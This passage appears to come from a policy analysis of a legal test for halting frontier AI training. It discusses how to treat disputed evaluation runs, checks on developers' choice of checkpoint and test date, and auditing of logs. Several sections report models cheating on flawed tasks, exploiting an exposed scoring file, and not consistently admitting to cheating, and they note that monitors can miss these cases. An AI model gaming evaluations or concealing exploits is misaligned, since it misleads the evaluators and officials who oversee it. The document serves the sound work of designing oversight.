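### When the panel can't decide

The law needs a default for runs where the logs don't show what happened or the members disagree. If doubt fires the trigger, these disputed runs count as successes; otherwise they count as failures. The table assumes that 12% of runs end in dispute, whether or not the model could have solved the task honestly.

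| Rule for disputed runs | Misses a 55% model | Wrongly halts a 45% model |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt does not fire the trigger | 65% | Under 1% |
| Doubt fires the trigger | Under 1% | 70% |
| Leave disputed runs out | 8% | 10% |
| Pause, repair the tasks and repeat the runs | 7% | 9% |

Neither default is good. Leaving the runs out looks much better only because of the assumption. A model may well take shortcuts mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly. If all 24 disputed runs were on such tasks and were left out, the test would wrongly halt the 45% model about 65% of the time. METR had a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

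The default also changes people's incentives. If crashes count as failures, a developer that hosts the test on its own servers benefits from every crash. If crashes count as successes, an evaluator who wants a halt needs only six crashes on top of 94 clean successes.

The rule in the last row of the table is the best. If there were doubt, training would pause immediately for a short, fixed period, say 21 days. The designer would repair the flawed tasks and the evaluator would repeat the 24 runs with the same frozen prompts, while the hash from day 0 would prove that the model hadn't changed. Six more successes would turn the pause into a halt. If the model solves the repaired tasks as often as the others, it will almost certainly reach six. If it can legitimately solve only a quarter of them, it will reach six about 58% of the time. Once the repairs are done, the test again has 200 clean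 runs and the same error rates as an ordinary test.

Arms-control treaties contain similar rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member state can demand an inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither state takes part in that decision. The council generally needs a two-thirds majority to act on other matters of substance, according to the *Executive Council* page of the OPCW, which runs the convention. The council can consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the cost, to discourage frivolous demands.

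The nuclear test-ban treaty, as published by its organisation, the CTBTO, uses both defaults within a single inspection. After the inspectors' progress report, they continue unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to stop them. But they may drill, or stay longer than 60 days, only if a majority votes in favour. A halt law could copy this by making the 21-day pause automatic and requiring the panel to vote for any extension.

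OpenAI has adopted a much faster version for its own training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system alerts staff when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's own employees make this decision, and nobody outside the company can check how often they call an alarm false.

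### Which choices the measures reach

The table shows what each measure does to the eight choices in the invented test.

| Choice | Pre-registration | Separation of duties | Random assignment | Personal sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which model | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| 2. When to test | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| 3. Which tasks | Exposed, after the verdict | Relocated to the designer | Untouched | Untouched |
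| 4. Elicitation | Exposed | Relocated in part to the designer, who sets the minimum | Relocated to an evaluator drawn by lot | Untouched |
| 5. Scoring | Removed in foreseen cases | Relocated to the certifier, or to the panel if no rule applies | Untouched | Exposed |
| 6. Exclusions | Removed in foreseen cases | Relocated to the certifier, or to the panel if no rule applies | Untouched | Exposed |
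| 7. Rule for the verdict | Exposed, before the test | Relocated to the designer | Untouched | Untouched |
| 8. Declaration | Removed in foreseen cases | Relocated to the certifier | Untouched | Exposed |

Half of the 32 cells are "untouched", and only three are "removed", all of which depend on the protocol's author having foreseen the case. That is why 24 odd runs could do so much damage. They reopened the scoring, the exclusions and the declaration at once.

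The random assignment column understates the lottery's effect. A lottery mainly takes away the developer's choice of evaluator, which isn't among the eight decisions listed because the list covers only what a tester decides after being chosen. Of those eight, the lottery changes only who does the elicitation. The random draw of tasks is part of sealed registration.

Personal sign-off doesn't affect elicitation. The official has to list deviations, but weak tuning that meets the registered minimum isn't a deviation, so the official could sign a truthful statement about a weak test.

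### The model and the date

The harsh judgments in the first two rows are warranted because none of the four measures would reveal that a developer had withheld its strongest model. The protocol can require the developer to submit that model, and an executive has to sign that it did, but the signature only identifies someone to punish if the deception is discovered. If a developer whose best model solves 55% of the tasks submits an older checkpoint that solves 47%, the submitted model will usually score below the threshold, even if the evaluator, the certifier and the official all do their jobs perfectly.

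Evaluators today also depend on what the developer gives them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. That was good access by current standards, but METR's report doesn't establish that OpenAI had nothing stronger. The model can also change after the test begins. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one the developer releases.

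To regulate which checkpoint the developer submits, the law would need to give an inspector access to the developer's training records and its list of saved models. The inspector could pick the checkpoint, or at least compare the submitted one with the others on a few benchmarks that need little compute.

The developer also controls the date, because day 0 is the day it chooses to register a model. It could register early, when the model solves 40% of the tasks and has almost no chance of reaching 50%, get its clearance, and then train for several more months. It could also put off registering until it wants to release the model, if nothing obliges it to register sooner.

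How much this matters depends on how fast models improve. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and in November put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At the faster rate, a model's time horizon could more than triple between two tests held six months apart. It could grow by about a third in the 45 days from registration to verdict, so when an official signs on day 45, the developer may already have a more capable model than the one being cleared. These rates describe the best models across the industry, and a single training run could progress faster or slower.

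The law could stop the developer from choosing the test date by requiring a test whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount, such as 50%, since the last test. Someone would then have to meter the computing power. Clearance should also cover only the registered model and a limited amount of further training.

The one advantage of letting the developer control both choices is speed. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the night before. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had chosen the model, the date and the meaning of the result, and it chose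 caution when in doubt. It could not have paused the work so quickly under a 46-day procedure. The law should therefore let a developer halt on its own evidence at any time, and require the full procedure only for clearing a model.

### How the measures affect one another

A lottery makes it harder for evaluators to build on earlier work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on OpenAI models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. This experience helped when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it could judge as a small step beyond GPT-5, a model it already knew. With ten evaluators in the pool, the chance that the one drawn has tested any of the developer's last three models is only about 27%.

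Evaluators can become too comfortable with a developer they have known for a long time, so some turnover is healthy. If the law requires two randomly drawn evaluators per test, each could serve for two consecutive tests of the same developer, with one replaced each time, so that one of them always knows the previous model. The regulator should also archive every evaluator's logs and prompts for the next evaluator.

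Sealing tasks reduces outside criticism. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked the public to comment on its draft guide to automated tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. In the invented test, the designer published the method 150 days before the model was ready. An outsider could have noticed that the method had no rule for exploits or crashes, but not that the scoring file was open, because that file was in the sealed tasks.

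A few specialists with access to the task bank could have caught such a flaw. If 6.5% of all the tasks are flawed in this way, as 13 of the 200 were, a reader who checks 50 tasks at random has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one flawed task. The reader would still have to recognise the flaw, and models have become very good at finding flaws that people overlook, so the designer should also run an older model on the bank with instructions to cheat.

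Some of the measures strengthen each other. Without random assignment, the developer of a model that cheats a lot could look for an evaluator whose house rule counts cheating as failure. A registered rule would make the choice of evaluator irrelevant, at least in the cases it covers. Separation of duties helps the official who signs, because it gives the complete logs to someone who didn't produce them.

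The official still has to read them. Charnock and colleagues treat a yes-or-no assurance about internal tests as the lowest level of disclosure and full transcripts as part of the highest. They note that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An official who signs based on such an assurance does little more than add a name to the certificate.

In the invented test, an automatic scoring program would have marked the 13 exploits as successes because the model did produce the right answers, so a summary would show 107 successes out of 200. The official would sign for a halt without learning that anyone could dispute it, and the developer's lawyers would soon find the 13 runs. Asking the model wouldn't have helped much, since AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating. AISI relies on an automated monitor and on people who read the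 transcripts, and warns that the monitor may miss some cases. If the official reads 20 logs chosen at random, there is about a 24% chance of missing all 13 exploits, so the official should also read every run that the monitor has flagged.
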